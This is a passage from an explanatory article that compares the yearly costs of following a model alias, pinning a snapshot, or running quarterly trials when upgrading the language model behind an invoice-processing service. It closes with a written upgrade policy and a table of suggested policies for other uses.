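The builder shouldn't update everything on the same timetable. If the invoice service has a website that runs on PHP, the builder had to install the October fix immediately but could leave the pinned model unchanged.

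### What three policies would cost

The builder has three realistic options. The service can follow an alias, stay on a pinned snapshot until the provider announces its retirement, or stay pinned and try new releases on a schedule. A rough calculation can compare them, starting from these assumptions:

- A tested upgrade, including changes to the prompt and a staged rollout, costs $4,000.
- A wrong or missing invoice costs $5 on average.
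- A 2-point regression spoils 200 of the 10,000 daily invoices, which costs $1,000 a day.

After four days, an unnoticed regression has therefore cost as much as a tested upgrade. A day on which every invoice fails costs $50,000, which is more than the cost of 12 tested upgrades.

Suppose the alias moves four times a year and each move has a 25% chance of causing a 2-point regression. The builder takes nine days to notice and return to the old snapshot, then spends $4,000 on testing and adapting to the new model. Each move also has a 2% chance of breaking the format of every reply for a day. The expected cost over a year is:

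4 × 25% × (9 × $1,000 + $4,000) + 4 × 2% × $50,000 = $17,000

With a pinned snapshot that lasts a year, the builder needs one tested upgrade a year. If waiting for the notice brings a 10% chance of missing the deadline and losing a day, the cost is:

$4,000 + 10% × $50,000 = $9,000

Under the third policy, the builder tries a new release every quarter but adopts only one of the four. A trial that doesn't lead to an upgrade costs $500, mostly for half a day of somebody's time. Because the builder starts early, the chance of losing a day falls to 1%:

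$4,000 + 3 × $500 + 1% × $50,000 = $6,000

The scheduled policy is the cheapest here, but only because the builder adopts one release a year. A tested upgrade every quarter would raise its cost to $16,500, almost as much as following the alias would cost.

The 25% is a guess, though some evidence supports a number near it. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell in 58.8% of their combinations of prompt and upgrade, but many of those upgrades skipped several models. In their results for moves from one model to the next, accuracy fell by at least 2 points in 15 of 32 cases. In Xu and Wu's newer data, two of the six averages for single-step upgrades fell by more than 2 points. Both studies kept the old prompts, and most of their tasks were probably harder than reading a printed invoice, so the chance for this service should be lower.

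The daily probes would take roughly nine days to detect a 2-point regression. If the errors also make live invoices fail the automatic checks, the builder could notice on the first day.

### When the ranking changes

The table shows the yearly cost of following the alias for other chances of regression and other detection times:

| Chance of regression per move | 1 day to detect | 4 days | 9 days | 30 days |
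|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | $5,600 | $6,600 | $10,800 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $7,200 | $9,200 | $17,600 |
| 25% | $9,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 50% | $14,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $72,000 |

The alias is cheaper than the $6,000 scheduled policy only if regressions are rare and the builder notices them within a few days. If detection takes nine days, the chance of a regression each time the alias moves must be below about 4%. Jayasuriya's figure for library updates is 2.3%, which may help explain why many developers let their libraries update automatically. The comparison is loose because a failing test could mean anything from a trivial change to a complete breakdown.

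The choice between the two pinned policies depends on the chance of missing a retirement date. Waiting for the notice is cheaper if that chance is below 4% a year, because the extra trials then cost more than the failures they prevent. If an outage would last two days, the threshold falls to 2.5%. A company with reliable alerts and a six-month notice period could reasonably wait, but one with only 60 days' notice that needs ten weeks to upgrade should not.

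The size of the service matters too. With 1,000 invoices a day instead of 10,000, a regression would cost $100 a day and a total failure $5,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, waiting for the notice would cost $4,500 a year, the alias $5,300 and the schedule $5,550. These differences are small enough that a team might choose based on convenience.

These figures leave out the benefits of a newer model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.5 with thinking turned off would save the service $11 a day, or about $4,000 a year. Halving its ten daily mistakes would save another $25 a day. At a combined $36 a day, the savings would cover the cost of an upgrade in about 16 weeks. The figures also use an average cost of $5 per mistake, although a single payment to a fraudulent supplier could cost far more than a tested upgrade.

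### A written policy for the invoice service

The calculation favours a pinned snapshot with quarterly trials. The builder can write this down as a few rules:

- **Trials:** In the first week of each quarter, run the acceptance test on the newest suitable snapshot that has been available for at least two weeks.
- **Planned upgrades:** Start an upgrade if the pinned snapshot could retire within 160 days. That allows 90 days until the next trial and 70 for the work.
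- **Early upgrades:** Adopt a model sooner if it should save more than $4,000 over the time the service will use it, or if it fixes a security weakness that affects invoices.
- **Urgent changes:** Skip the waiting period if an attack works on the pinned model or the provider withdraws it early, and use the emergency procedure.
- **Responsibility:** Name one person who runs the trials and another who takes over when that person is away.

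The second rule would have helped with Sonnet 4.6. On 1 October 2026, its earliest retirement date was 139 days away, so the builder would have started the upgrade then and finished before Christmas.

### Policies for other uses

Other applications need different policies, mainly because their mistakes cost different amounts and take different times to notice:

| Use | Suggested policy | Reason |
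|---|---|---|
| Casual chat feature | Follow an alias for generally available models, and run a set of test conversations every week | A person reads each reply, and a slightly worse answer usually does little harm |
| Structured data extraction | Pin a snapshot, try new releases every quarter and upgrade about once a year | Another program acts on the output, so errors can spread before anyone sees them |
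| Agent with access to tools | Pin a snapshot, test each new release within a few weeks and adopt security improvements quickly | An old model may be easier to attack, while an untested one may take harmful actions |
| Regulated decision | Pin a snapshot, change it only after a documented review and negotiate a longer notice period | The company has to show that it tested the system it used, and a new review may take months |
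| Research study | Keep one snapshot for the whole study, save every response and repeat the main analysis with an open-weight model | A change halfway through could look like a finding, and other researchers may lose access to the hosted model |
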